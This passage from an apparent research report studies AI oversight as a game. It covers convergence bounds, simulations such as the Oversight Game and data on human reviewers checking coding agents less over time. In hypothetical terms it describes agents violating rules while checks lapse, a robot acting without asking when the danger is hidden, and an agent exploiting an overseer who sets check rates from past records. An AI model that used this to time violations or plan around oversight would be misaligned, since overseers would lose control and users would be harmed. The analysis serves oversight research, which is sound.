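Each switch takes longer than the last because the old option has built up a larger lead. When the players reach the cell worth 5, row 3 would have earned 136 points against the column player's past moves, and row 2 would have earned nothing. Each round after that adds 5 to row 3's total and 6 to row 2's. The gap closes by 1 per round, so the row player takes 136 rounds to switch. By then the column player's current option has an even larger lead, and the column player's next switch takes 816 rounds. In Panageas and colleagues' experiment,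 the players first reach the equilibrium cell in round 990.

Continuing the same arithmetic by hand for larger spirals gives about 4.6 million rounds when each player has six options and about 106 billion when each has eight. For n options, the paper's lower bound grows like 4ⁿ × ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, which is faster than exponential. The bound holds however the players break ties. If they start from a random cell instead of the corner, the lower bound on the expected time is smaller by a factor of n².

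Current play settles well before average play in this game. Both players choose the equilibrium cell in every round from round 990 on, but the column player never chose column 3 before then. Column 3 makes up 90 percent of the column player's choices to date only in round 9,890.

The spiral also shows that a loose ε can admit poor outcomes. With six options, payoffs run up to 11, and at each stop a player could gain at most 1 by switching options, or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting cell is therefore already a 0.1-equilibrium, although the players get only an eleventh of what they could. The proof by Panageas and colleagues concerns much greater accuracy, requiring for six options that neither player could gain more than about seven billionths of a point.

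This game has a shared payoff, so it is also a potential game, and the polynomial bound for policy gradient applies to it. "Exponential" and "polynomial" describe how the two bounds grow as games get bigger or accuracy improves, so an assessor can't use these labels to tell which number is larger in a small game. The spiral with six options takes 4.6 million rounds, while the policy-gradient bound for just two actions and ε = 0.1 was 576 million.

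In games that have neither a potential nor fully opposed payoffs, fictitious play may never come close to equilibrium. Goldberg, Savani and colleagues (2011), in *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games*, constructed games in which the players cycle through options forever, spending longer on each one than on the one before. Both players' average behavior stays almost half the payoff range short of a best response. For the software team, half the range would be 10 units per task.

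Fictitious play converges in every two-player game where one side has only two options, as Goldberg and colleagues note. This covers the simplest oversight games, in which the overseer either checks or doesn't. The guarantee no longer applies if the overseer can also skim and the agent has several ways to overstep. The smallest known example of non-convergence, by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, has three options per player.

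Even in the exempt case, only average play converges. Under fictitious play in the team's game, the team checks whenever the agent's violation rate so far exceeds 5 percent, and the agent violates whenever the team's check rate so far is below 20 percent. If the first task is an undetected violation, and at a tie the team skips the check and the agent complies, the team checks tasks 2 to 40 and then stops. The next violation comes in task 197, after the check rate has fallen below 20 percent, and nine in a row go undetected before the team starts checking again. Later runs of 16 and 23 undetected violations begin at tasks 572 and 1,137.

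The average check rate approaches 20 percent, with successive peaks at 98, 41, 32 and 27 percent. But in any given task the team checks with a probability of either 0 or 1, so play in a single task never resembles the equilibrium, and the runs of undetected violations get longer as the average gets closer to 20 percent.

### Slow convergence of current play

The replicator rule made play circle the equilibrium in the team's game. It is the limiting case of *multiplicative weights*, a rule that increases an option's weight by a factor after a good result and shrinks it after a bad one. An *optimistic* version damps the circling by counting the latest result twice, the second time as a forecast of the next result, and its current play does approach equilibrium in zero-sum games. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024)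 proves that no number of rounds is enough to guarantee that this version's current play is close to equilibrium in every such game, even if each player has only two options and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Their result bears directly on oversight, because the game in their proof has the incentives of an inspection game. The proof uses a table with a small number δ in it:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
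|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

The row player wants this number to be small and the column player wants it to be large. Suppose row 1 means complying, row 2 violating, column 1 skipping the check and column 2 checking. Skipping is then better for the column player by δ if the row player complies, and checking is better by 1 if the row player violates. An overseer who loses δ from each check and 1 + δ from each undetected violation has these incentives. With δ = 1/19, they are the software team's incentives divided by 19. The agent's incentives differ from the earlier example because the agent now loses about as much from getting caught as it gains from getting away with a violation. At equilibrium the overseer therefore checks 52.5 percent of tasks instead of 20 percent, while the agent still violates in 5 percent.

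(The zero-sum form is less of a restriction than it seems. Multiply the agent's payoffs in the team's original game by 4 and add to each side's payoffs a term that only the other side controls. The game becomes zero-sum, and nobody's best response changes. Multiplying the payoffs does make the agent learn four times as fast under these rules, so a bound would have to allow for that.)

The delay arises in three stages. At first, each side chooses between its options with equal probability, so violations are common and the overseer accumulates strong evidence for checking. The agent responds by complying almost all the time. In the second stage, the overseer slowly learns that checking is no longer worthwhile. Each task without a violation reduces the evidence for checking by at most δ, so this takes a number of tasks proportional to 1/δ, during which the agent accumulates evidence that complying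 is better. In the third stage, the check rate drops below its equilibrium level and violating becomes the better choice, but the agent keeps complying until new evidence outweighs the old. Meanwhile, the overseer keeps cutting back, so checks become much too rare before the agent reacts. The cycle then repeats with smaller swings.

In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of the agent's rare option fell below e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²², and Cai and colleagues needed a thousand digits of precision to track it. Yet the equilibrium probability of that option is about 1 in 100, and play later moves back towards it. An observer who saw no violations while the probability was this low could not have inferred that the agent had settled on complying.

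The delay grows with the stakes, since 1/δ is roughly the damage from a violation divided by the cost of a check. For optimistic multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1, the theorem gives a delay of at least 0.66/δ rounds. If the damage is 10,000 times the cost of a check, and the resulting δ is small enough for the theorem to apply, the delay is at least about 6,600 rounds, and full convergence takes longer.

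In the same run, average play's distance from equilibrium shrinks like 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, so getting ten times closer takes only ten times as many rounds. A safety claim based on average play could therefore be correct while the overseer is currently checking far too little.

The delay occurs because the rule never discards old evidence, whereas *optimistic gradient descent-ascent* does. This method changes the violation rate in proportion to the latest payoff difference. Once the rate reaches zero, further evidence for complying has no effect, so the rate can rise again as soon as violating has the higher payoff. In every two-player zero-sum game, the method's current play approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, with a constant that depends only on the number of options and the size of the payoffs.

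The proof assumes fixed learning rates. Cai and colleagues conjecture that shrinking the rates over time would not help, because players who learn more slowly keep moving in the wrong direction for longer. In their simulations, adaptive rates made the cycles smaller but slower. They did not determine how soon these learning rules first come close to equilibrium, which could be much earlier than when they start to stay close.

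### Bounds that grow with the number of players

The results so far concern particular learning rules. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How Long to Equilibrium?*, asked how much information players must exchange under any rule if each initially knows only its own payoffs. They proved that the amount needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Players who communicate through their actions reveal only a little information per round, so this also limits how fast they can reach equilibrium.

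The number of players matters because each player's payoff table has one entry for every combination of choices. With two options each, two players produce four combinations, so the team and its agent could each tell the other four numbers. Thirty players produce more than a billion combinations. This bound is therefore irrelevant to one overseer and one AI system, but it could affect a company in which dozens of reviewers and agents all respond to one another.

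Hart and Mansour also found that reaching a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be linked, requires communication that grows only polynomially with the number of players. Software that assigns each reviewer certain tasks to check links their choices in this way, so a large organization might reach a stable pattern much sooner than the Nash bound suggests. An analyst would then have to calculate the harm under that pattern, because it can differ from the harm at the Nash equilibrium.

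### Converting rounds into calendar time

Converting a bound in rounds into a settling time requires defining a round. One assumption is that both sides can change their behavior after every task, and that the team's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day. Another is that behavior changes only at a weekly policy review. For the spiral game, these two assumptions give the following times until both players choose the equilibrium.

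| Options per player | Rounds | At 1,000 rounds a day | At one round a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 990 | 1 day | 19 years |
| 6 | 4.6 million | 12.5 years | 88,000 years |
| 8 | 106 billion | 290,000 years | 2 billion years |

With four options, the delay would be either too short to notice or longer than any deployment, depending on the choice of unit. The unit hardly matters when there are eight options.

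The lower bound for current play is much less alarming. At 1,000 rounds a day, 6,600 rounds take about a week. If both sides learn a hundred times more slowly, the same formula gives 660,000 rounds, or almost two years. The favorable bound of 576 million policy-gradient steps corresponds to about 1,600 years, even if each gradient could be measured exactly from one task. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't rule out settling in an afternoon, so it neither supports a safety claim nor counts against one.

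### Do the bounds describe an overseer and an AI system?

In the spiral game, every improvement is small compared with the payoff the players already have, and most of the better options yield nothing until the other player has moved. This structure is unusual, and there is no evidence that oversight has it. Panageas and colleagues also cite a more favorable result for fictitious play in zero-sum games whose payoff table is zero except on the diagonal. If the players always break ties the same way, the time needed grows only like 1/ε² and is polynomial in the number of options. The game that Cai and colleagues use is harder to dismiss, since in oversight the loss from a check is normally small and the loss from a violation is large.

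The number of strategies depends on how the analyst describes the AI system. Suppose an agent can comply or overstep in each of 20 kinds of situation. If each strategy is a complete plan covering all 20, there are 2²⁰ strategies, or about a million, and a bound exponential in that number is too large to be useful. If the analyst describes the same system as a Markov game, there are 20 states with two actions each, and the policy-gradient bound grows only in proportion to the number of states if everything else stays the same. A language model chooses among far more possible outputs, but it doesn't learn about each separately, because training on one situation changes its behavior in others. Ding and colleagues cover a simple version of this, in which estimated values are linear in a fixed set of features, and leave neural networks to future work.

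All of these rules are also idealizations of how people learn. Reviewers don't compute gradients or keep a complete tally of an agent's record. The Roth–Erev rule, which economists designed to fit human behavior, adds up past payoffs without discarding any. It resembles the rules that converge slowly in the proof by Cai and colleagues, but their theorem doesn't cover it. A reviewer who overreacts to last week's incident forgets older evidence quickly and might therefore adapt faster.

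The upper bounds assume that both sides keep following the same learning rule. A deployed model follows no learning rule while it stays fixed, and a system that could anticipate the overseer's rule might do better by planning around it than by responding to it. Cai and colleagues mention auction research in which others can exploit bidders who rely on average past results, while bidders who use gradient descent don't have this weakness. An agent may be able to similarly exploit an overseer who sets the check rate from the agent's lifetime record.

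None of these theorems gives a usable settling time for a particular deployment. They do show that an assessor has to measure how fast each side responds to new results, how long old results keep influencing it, and how the cost of a check compares with the damage from a violation.

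## Measuring violations while both sides learn in simulation

A simulation can count the violations that occur during learning, whereas the theorems only limit how long learning can take. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) trains an AI player and an overseer together, first on a small grid and then with language models. The paper focuses mainly on where the two sides end up, so readers have to estimate most of the harm during learning from the set-up and learning curves.

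### The Oversight Game

At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. The AI player chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and at the same time the human player chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The human examines the proposal only if the AI asks and the human oversees, and can then replace the action or shut the agent down. In all other cases the proposal goes ahead. Choosing to oversee has no effect when the AI plays, so the check rate can be lower than the oversee rate. If both players choose at random, the human oversees half the time but checks only 25 percent of proposals.

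Both players receive the same reward. They lose a large amount for each unsafe action that goes ahead and a small amount each time the AI asks or the human oversees. Because the reward is shared, this is a potential game, and independent policy gradient provably converges to an equilibrium. With the numbers from the grid experiment, a step that would lead into danger gives both players the following:

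| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the AI to play and the human to trust. In the second case, switching alone to asking or overseeing incurs a 0.1 penalty and changes nothing else. Overman and Bayati prove that there is a safe pair of policies with as little oversight as possible, and that neither side can improve on it without giving up safety. But the players may not find it, because they could instead converge to the equilibrium without checks.

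The starting probability of human oversight, p, matters here. Asking spares the AI an average loss of 50p but takes 0.1 from its reward, so the AI does better by asking whenever p is above 0.2 percent. The experiments start with p far above that threshold.

### Violations on the grid

Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a grid of 10 by 12 cells, froze the agent, and then put lava in three places on its route. Left alone, the agent walks through all three. The human player can recognize lava but doesn't know the way to the goal, so overseeing replaces the agent's proposed step with a random one that avoids lava. The players learned for 5,000 iterations, each based on a batch of 32 trips. The violation rate fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 iterations, while both sides went from intervening at about half of all steps to intervening at 28 percent.

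By iteration 2,500, the players had made 80,000 trips. Overman and Bayati don't say what the 15 percent violation rate is a share of, so the number of violations is uncertain. If it is the share of trips with a violation, and it fell in a straight line to zero, about 6,000 trips went through lava. But the shortest route has 20 steps, and three lava crossings in 20 steps are exactly 15 percent, so the rate is more likely a share of steps. In that case, there were about 120,000 violations (an average of 7.5 percent of 1.6 million steps). Both numbers would be lower if the rate dropped steeply at first. Since the final rate is zero, all of these violations are excess harm. For a software team whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, 80,000 trips would correspond to 80 days of work.

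The reported rates can also understate violations during training. They come from 50 *greedy* trips at each checkpoint, in which each player takes its most probable option, whereas in training the players choose at random according to their probabilities. Suppose that at a dangerous step the AI asks with a probability of 90 percent and the human oversees with the same probability. A greedy trip has no violation at that step. In training, the AI asks and the human oversees only 81 percent of the time, and in the other 19 percent the agent walks into the lava. The reported rate can therefore reach zero while violations continue. Fifty trips are also a small sample. If 5 percent of greedy trips had a violation, about one checkpoint in 13 would still show none.

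In a variant, each player incurs its own penalties, and the human's penalty for overseeing is ten times the AI's penalty for asking. Violations again fall to zero, with the AI asking at about 40 percent of steps and the human overseeing at about 32 percent. These averages don't show whether the AI asks and the human oversees at the same dangerous steps, which is the only thing that prevents violations.

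### Language models in both roles

For the second experiment, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 PM but doesn't say when the access should end. Each scenario became a sequence of about ten steps, about two of them risky. A risky step usually has a 70 to 95 percent chance of causing a violation, but it never causes one if the AI asks and the human oversees. A violation subtracts 18 to 50 points, each ask and each decision to oversee subtracts 3, and completing the task adds 30.

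Both players use the same 30-billion-parameter language model. Each has its own *adapter*, a small set of added weights, and training changes only the adapters. The players trained on 114 scenarios for up to 200 iterations of 16 episodes and were tested on the other 30 scenarios. Averaged over ten runs, the reward rose from near −20 to +8.4 on the test scenarios and +3.5 in training. At the end, the AI asked and the human oversaw at about 99 percent of risky steps and fewer than 4 percent of safe ones.

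Overman and Bayati don't report how many violations occurred, and the number can't be reliably inferred from the reward. In the smart-lock scenario, a pair that always asks and oversees scores about −18 with no violations, while a pair that never does either scores −32 and averages 1.55 violations per task. A starting reward near −20 could therefore reflect many violations, many needless checks, or both.

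The players' choices give a rough estimate of the initial violation rate. At risky steps, the ask rate and the oversee rate both started at around 85 percent. If the choices were independent, asking and overseeing coincided at 72 percent of risky steps, leaving 28 percent unchecked. With two risky steps per task and an 80 percent chance of a violation at each unchecked step, that gives about 0.45 violations per task.

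Violations would continue after the players had learned what to do, because 10 percent of all choices in training were random. This practice, called *exploration*, lets a learner try options it would otherwise neglect. Overman and Bayati attribute the gap between training and test rewards to exploration, and the size of the gap is consistent with that. If a random choice picks either option equally often, each player chooses wrongly at about 5 percent of risky steps even when fully trained, which leaves almost 10 percent of these steps unchecked. That produces about 0.16 violations per task, which would lower the reward by 3 to 8 points. The actual gap is about 5 points. On these assumptions, a full run of 3,200 tasks would include roughly 600 violations, most of them due to exploration. The test reward does not reflect the violations caused by exploration, which are harmless in a simulator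 but would harm people if the two sides explored this much on real work.

The overseer in this experiment had several advantages over a person. Its prompt told it to oversee when an action was risky, which probably explains why it started at 85 percent. It received the penalty right after every violation, even one it hadn't checked, whereas a real team may never learn of a violation it missed. Its checks never missed anything. Overman and Bayati leave experiments with human overseers to future work. They describe their ten runs as successful but don't report whether any others failed, and a failed run could have caused the most harm.

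A lower starting rate of oversight could have changed the outcome. An unchecked risky step loses 32 points on average (an 80 percent chance of losing 40), so asking benefits the AI only if the human oversees more than about 9 percent of the time. If the human started at 2 percent, like the software team in its slow start, the AI would at first learn to stop asking. Meanwhile, the human would be learning to oversee, because the AI still asked often. If the AI stopped asking before the human's rate passed 9 percent, both would end up in the equilibrium without checks.

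### A guarantee that covers the path

Overman and Bayati also prove a theorem about the path, which they call *path-monotonic alignment*. It assumes that the game is a potential game and that being asked less often does not in itself make the human worse off. Under these assumptions, if the AI only switches from asking to playing, one state at a time, and no switch lowers its own value, then no switch lowers the human's value either.

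In a potential game, the human's value is the sum of the potential Φ and a term U that depends only on the AI's policy. Φ changes by the same amount as the AI's value, so it doesn't fall. By the second condition, U doesn't fall when the AI asks less. The human's value therefore doesn't fall at any step along the path.

This is the closest thing in any of these models to a guarantee for the period before equilibrium, but it protects the human's value and can still allow more violations. Suppose a step has a 5 percent chance of causing 40 points of damage to each player, asking deducts 3 points from each, and the human always oversees. If the AI stops asking, each player avoids the 3-point deduction but loses an average of 2 points to damage. The human's value rises by 1, and violations go from none to one in every 20 such steps.

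The guarantee can also hold when behavior starts out unsafe and stays that way. If the human on the grid always trusts, each time the AI stops asking at a dangerous step, it saves both players 0.1 points. Every condition of the theorem holds and the human's value rises a little, but the agent still walks through lava three times per trip. This path ends at the equilibrium without checks. The theorem doesn't cover the AI starting to ask, which is the change that would help.

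The theorem also assumes that the human's policy is fixed, so it does not apply when both sides learn. Suppose each player on the grid responds optimally to the other's last choice at a dangerous step, starting with the AI asking and the human trusting. The AI switches to playing because the human was trusting, and the human switches to overseeing because the AI was asking. Next time, the AI asks because the human was overseeing, and the human trusts because the AI was playing. This cycle repeats, so the AI never asks while the human is overseeing, and every proposal goes into the lava. Players who adjust gradually, as in the experiments, are less prone to this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

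If the players' rewards differ by private costs of up to κ per step, Overman and Bayati prove only that one such change lowers the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In the grid variant with unequal costs, κ is 0.5. With the γ of 0.99 that they used to train the original agent, the bound is 200 points, equal to the penalty for passing through lava four times. The unguarded agent passes through lava only three times per trip, so the bound gives no protection in practice.

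### An overseer who learns from accidents

In the Oversight Game, both players know what state they are in. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a case where the AI knows its proposal is dangerous and the human doesn't. The paper contains no simulation, but it gives a formula for the number of harmful actions that occur before the human starts to oversee.

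In its main example, a warehouse robot notices that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so its planned grasp would probably topple the stack. The supervisor can't see this. She values a safe grasp at 430 and a dangerous one at −840, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of danger. She therefore expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would trust the robot even if it asked. Since asking is penalized and wouldn't change her decision, the robot goes ahead without asking. She would oversee only if she thought the chance of danger was above 34 percent.

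She learns from each outcome by Bayes' rule, which changes the log-odds of danger, ln(q/(1 − q)) for a probability q, by the logarithm of the ratio of that outcome's probability if the danger is real to its probability if it isn't. Let L be the distance in log-odds from her starting belief to her threshold, η the average change per outcome when the danger is real, and M the largest possible upward change. The expected number of harmful actions before she starts overseeing is between L/η and (L + M)/η.

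How long this takes depends mostly on how visible the harm is. Suppose the supervisor starts at 5 percent and her threshold is 34 percent. If a dangerous action causes a visible accident half the time and a safe one 1 percent of the time, the formula gives between one and four harmful actions. If the rates are 2 percent and 1 percent, it gives between about 580 and 760. These are the expected delays for a supervisor who applies Bayes' rule perfectly and knows both accident rates in advance.

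A question from the AI can shorten the delay. If the supervisor knows that the robot asks only when there is danger, she can infer the danger from a single question. Tong shows that the failure then ends after one round, even if she takes a question into account only from the next round on. But the AI must have learned to ask selectively, and she must know that it has, so questions are least informative early on, when she needs them most. At the start of the tool-use experiment, the AI asked at about 85 percent of risky steps and 40 to 50 percent of safe ones. At those rates, a question would raise the supervisor's estimate of the risk from 5 percent to only about 9 percent. At the final rates of about 99 and 4 percent, a question would raise it to about 57 percent, well above her threshold.

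Tong analyzes learning from outcomes and learning from questions separately, and leaves the best combination of the two as an open problem.

### When scrutiny falls before harm rises

The payoffs in the simulations by Bashir and colleagues, in which users monitor AI developers, show how scrutiny can decline for a long time without consequences. Each user interacts with a developer for ten rounds. The developer earns 4 per round if the user adopts its product, pays 0.5 for making it safe and loses 0.1 to penalties if it is unsafe. A safe developer thus earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but a user who checks leaves after the first round, which reduces the average to 0.39. If x is the share of users who never check and everyone else checks, being unsafe pays when

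3.9x + 0.39(1 − x) > 3.5,

or when x is above about 89 percent. Until then, more and more users can stop checking and developers still have no reason to change. An observer who tracked only the safety of the products would see no warning.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learn by *Q-learning*. Each keeps a running estimate of every strategy's payoff and picks the strategy with the highest estimate, except for 1 percent of the time, when it picks at random. When the monitoring cost is high, more users switch to unchecked adoption partway through the run, and safe development then declines. At a monitoring cost of 2, developers end up unsafe and almost no users adopt their products, so most of the harm to users occurs earlier, while many still adopt without checking. Multiplying the final adoption rate by the final share of unsafe developers would miss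 almost all of this harm.

The learning rule affects both how behavior changes and where it settles. At a monitoring cost of 1, adoption collapsed under the replicator equations, but with Q-learning some users kept checking occasionally, which kept most developers safe. With a learning rate four times as high, these users disappeared sooner, and all developers became unsafe at a cost of 1.5. More exploration helped, since random choices can keep useful checks going. When 10 percent of choices were random, 56 percent of developers remained safe even at a cost of 2. In the tool-use experiment, by contrast, exploration was probably the largest source of violations, since random choices can also skip checks that the players have already learned to make.

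### Logging and reporting harm

A simulator already has to detect every violation to calculate the reward, so logging them takes almost no extra work. For each decision, researchers should record the run and iteration, whether the proposed action was unsafe, what each player chose and with what probability, and whether the choice came from exploration. They should also record whether the action took effect, how much damage it did, and whether the overseer found out.

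The main result to report is the running total of excess harm,

E(T) = Σ (hₜ − H), added up over t = 1 to T,

with the harm hₜ and its equilibrium level H counted per training episode. It should come from the behavior that actually occurred in training, with harm due to exploration shown separately, because a deployed system may explore more or less. If H comes from a theorem, researchers should also measure the harm in the last part of the run, since the players may have reached a different equilibrium or none. Any rate needs a stated denominator, such as episodes, steps or risky steps.

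Averages over runs can hide how the harm arose. If safe behavior collapses suddenly but at a different time in each of 50 runs, the average declines smoothly, and a reader would expect a gradual warning that did not occur in any run. A study should therefore plot individual runs, report the worst run as well as the median, and include runs that never settled.

Researchers should also repeat the experiment from several starting points. For the tool-use game, these should include an overseer who starts below the 9 percent threshold and one who is penalized only for violations that somebody discovers.

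## Estimating how human scrutiny changes with experience

Researchers chose how fast the overseer learns in the simulations, but they have to measure that speed in real reviewers, and they have tried to in only a few studies. These studies measure different things, such as how often reviewers approve, how often they step in and how many planted errors they notice. All of these matter because experience can change both how often reviewers check and the share of violations that a check catches.

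### Seven months of reviews

The longest record comes from GitHub, where a person or an agent proposes a change to a project as a *pull request* and somebody reviews it. Yu and colleagues used a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to projects with at least 100 stars. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed ten or more of them. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, with a median of 17 each. A review can approve the pull request, request changes or only comment.

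The study sorted each person's reviews by date, divided them into tenths, and pooled each tenth across reviewers. The comment-only share below is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

| Outcome of the review | First tenth | Fifth tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 33.3% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 60.5% | 52.0% |

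Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code also fell 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last.

Requests for changes fell by almost half by the fifth tenth and then stayed between 5.6 and 7.3 percent, while the approval rate kept rising, by about four points in each of the last two tenths. Somebody who tracked only requests for changes would have concluded that reviewers had settled halfway through, even though their approval rate was still rising when the data ended.

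The size of the change depends on the comparison. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history into an early and a late half, approval rose only from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, because averaging over halves dilutes the extremes at either end. The study gives little information about any particular reviewer. About 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and the rest did not change, but much of this variation could be luck. A reviewer with 17 reviews and a constant one-in-three chance of approving would typically see a difference of around 23 points between the two halves by chance alone, and the actual spread across reviewers was 25 points.

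It also doesn't give a time constant, because a tenth of a reviewer's experience is one review for someone who wrote ten and ten reviews for someone who wrote a hundred.

### Three explanations for the rise in approvals

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that the agents deserve more trust. They may have approved more to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favor habituation under a growing workload. A model of reviewer overload appears later, among the ways to reduce harm.

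Some of its evidence counts against simpler explanations. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they would also have approved more code written by people. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of agent-written ones rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. Smaller pull requests don't explain the rise either, because the typical size of the agents' pull requests did not shrink. But agents may have taken over the easier changes and left people with harder ones, which could lower approval of human-written code even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. The comparison is also between monthly averages, and only 26 reviewers had reviewed enough agent-written pull requests in both periods to compare each reviewer's earlier and later decisions.

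Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by fitting a model to each reviewer's record, and found that experience accounted for nearly all of the trend. But experience and time increase together within each record, so their effects are hard to tell apart with only 17 reviews.

The argument for habituation rests mainly on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many. Yu and colleagues reason that reviewers who had only gained trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. However, a careful reviewer also has less to comment on when the code is better. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't measure how long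 reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure the quality of the agents' code, which could have changed because all four main agents received updates during 2025. Suppose reviewers at first approved exactly the sound pull requests, 27.9 percent of the total. If the sound share then rose to 42.4 percent, the approval rate would have risen as observed even if reviewers never made a mistake. If the sound share stayed at 27.9 percent, at least a third of the changes approved at the end were defective. The approval data fit both cases. Only tracking the code after approval could distinguish them, and defects can take a long time to be discovered.

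### Planted errors

An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting errors of known severity. Anthropic did this with its paid testers, whose catch rate fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. This decline can't be due to better agents, because the planted command was always clearly dangerous. But each tester saw at most one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

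If the decline is exponential and the 5 percent applies at prompt fifty, the time constant is about 41 prompts. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, so scrutiny could decline this much within one working day. It may recover overnight, which the experiment did not test. The GitHub study covers months, so the two declines could be separate processes. A team that records only a daily average would miss the decline within the day.

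Although the catch rate fell by more than two thirds, the share of dangerous commands that got through rose only from 83 to 95 percent, because reviewers caught so few to begin with. The same proportional decline from habituation would do much more damage to a careful team. Reviewers who started out catching 90 percent of violations would end up catching about 26 percent, and undetected violations would increase more than sevenfold.

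### Do experienced users oversee better or just less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study that The Decoder and Digital Watch reported on, presents a more favorable picture. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

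Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which isn't necessarily a loss of oversight. If that is right, a falling check rate would overstate the loss of scrutiny. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. This fits the same view, since users do push back on decisions that affect a lot of work.

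Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a violation. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have stopped a violation, but the study doesn't measure how many did, or how many violations users missed.

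The interruption rate could also have risen without anybody paying more attention. A user who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing a request, while a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt. Let x be the interruption rate under manual approval and y the rate under automatic approval, and assume that the shares of sessions are also the shares of turns. The reported figures then require

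0.8x + 0.2y = 5 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 9,

which gives x = 1 percent and y = 21 percent. So if people interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval, the change of mode explains the entire increase. That is a large ratio, and it probably doesn't explain everything. Anthropic could test this by comparing new and experienced users within automatically approved sessions only.

Whether switching to automatic approval makes oversight worse depends on how well manual approval worked. Suppose manual approval stops 13.6 percent of violations, the overall catch rate of the paid testers, and monitoring an automatically approved session stops a share m. Moving another 20 percent of sessions to automatic approval then changes the overall catch rate by 0.2 × (m − 0.136). Monitoring only has to stop more than about one violation in seven to be an improvement, but nobody has measured whether users manage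 this. They also have to intervene in time, because they can interrupt a long series of bad edits but can't stop a report that the agent has already published.

The comparison has further weaknesses. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study, a user needed about five sessions a day for five months, so the right-hand end of the curve describes unusually heavy users who liked the product. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that newcomers tended to approve each action because manual approval was the default. That default has since changed, so today's new users start from a different point. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87 percent of the simplest agent actions had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent of actions on the most complex tasks, where the agent's work is hardest to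 follow.

The interruption rate may be leveling off among the most experienced users, but there are too few of them for Anthropic to be sure. Other user behavior was still changing in mid-2026. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

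### What practitioners say about their own habits

Surveys can help explain these changes, although they measure what people believe about themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. In the same group, 31.8 percent said they step back after an agent has worked reliably several times.

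The answers also suggest that people check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. If people behaved this way, they could check far fewer requests and still look at most of the dangerous actions. But the paid testers, who admittedly had no code of their own at stake, approved 86 percent of plainly dangerous commands. People may also overestimate how careful they are. In the survey, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully.

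Experience, deadlines and stories about agents can all change how closely people review an agent's requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another described abandoning review almost entirely when something was due in three hours. A third became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. A reviewer's scrutiny can therefore change from one day to the next for reasons unrelated to the agent's record. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. The same caution applies to fitting a learning rule to approval logs, because considered and hurried approvals look the same in a log.

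### How long a failure keeps people alert

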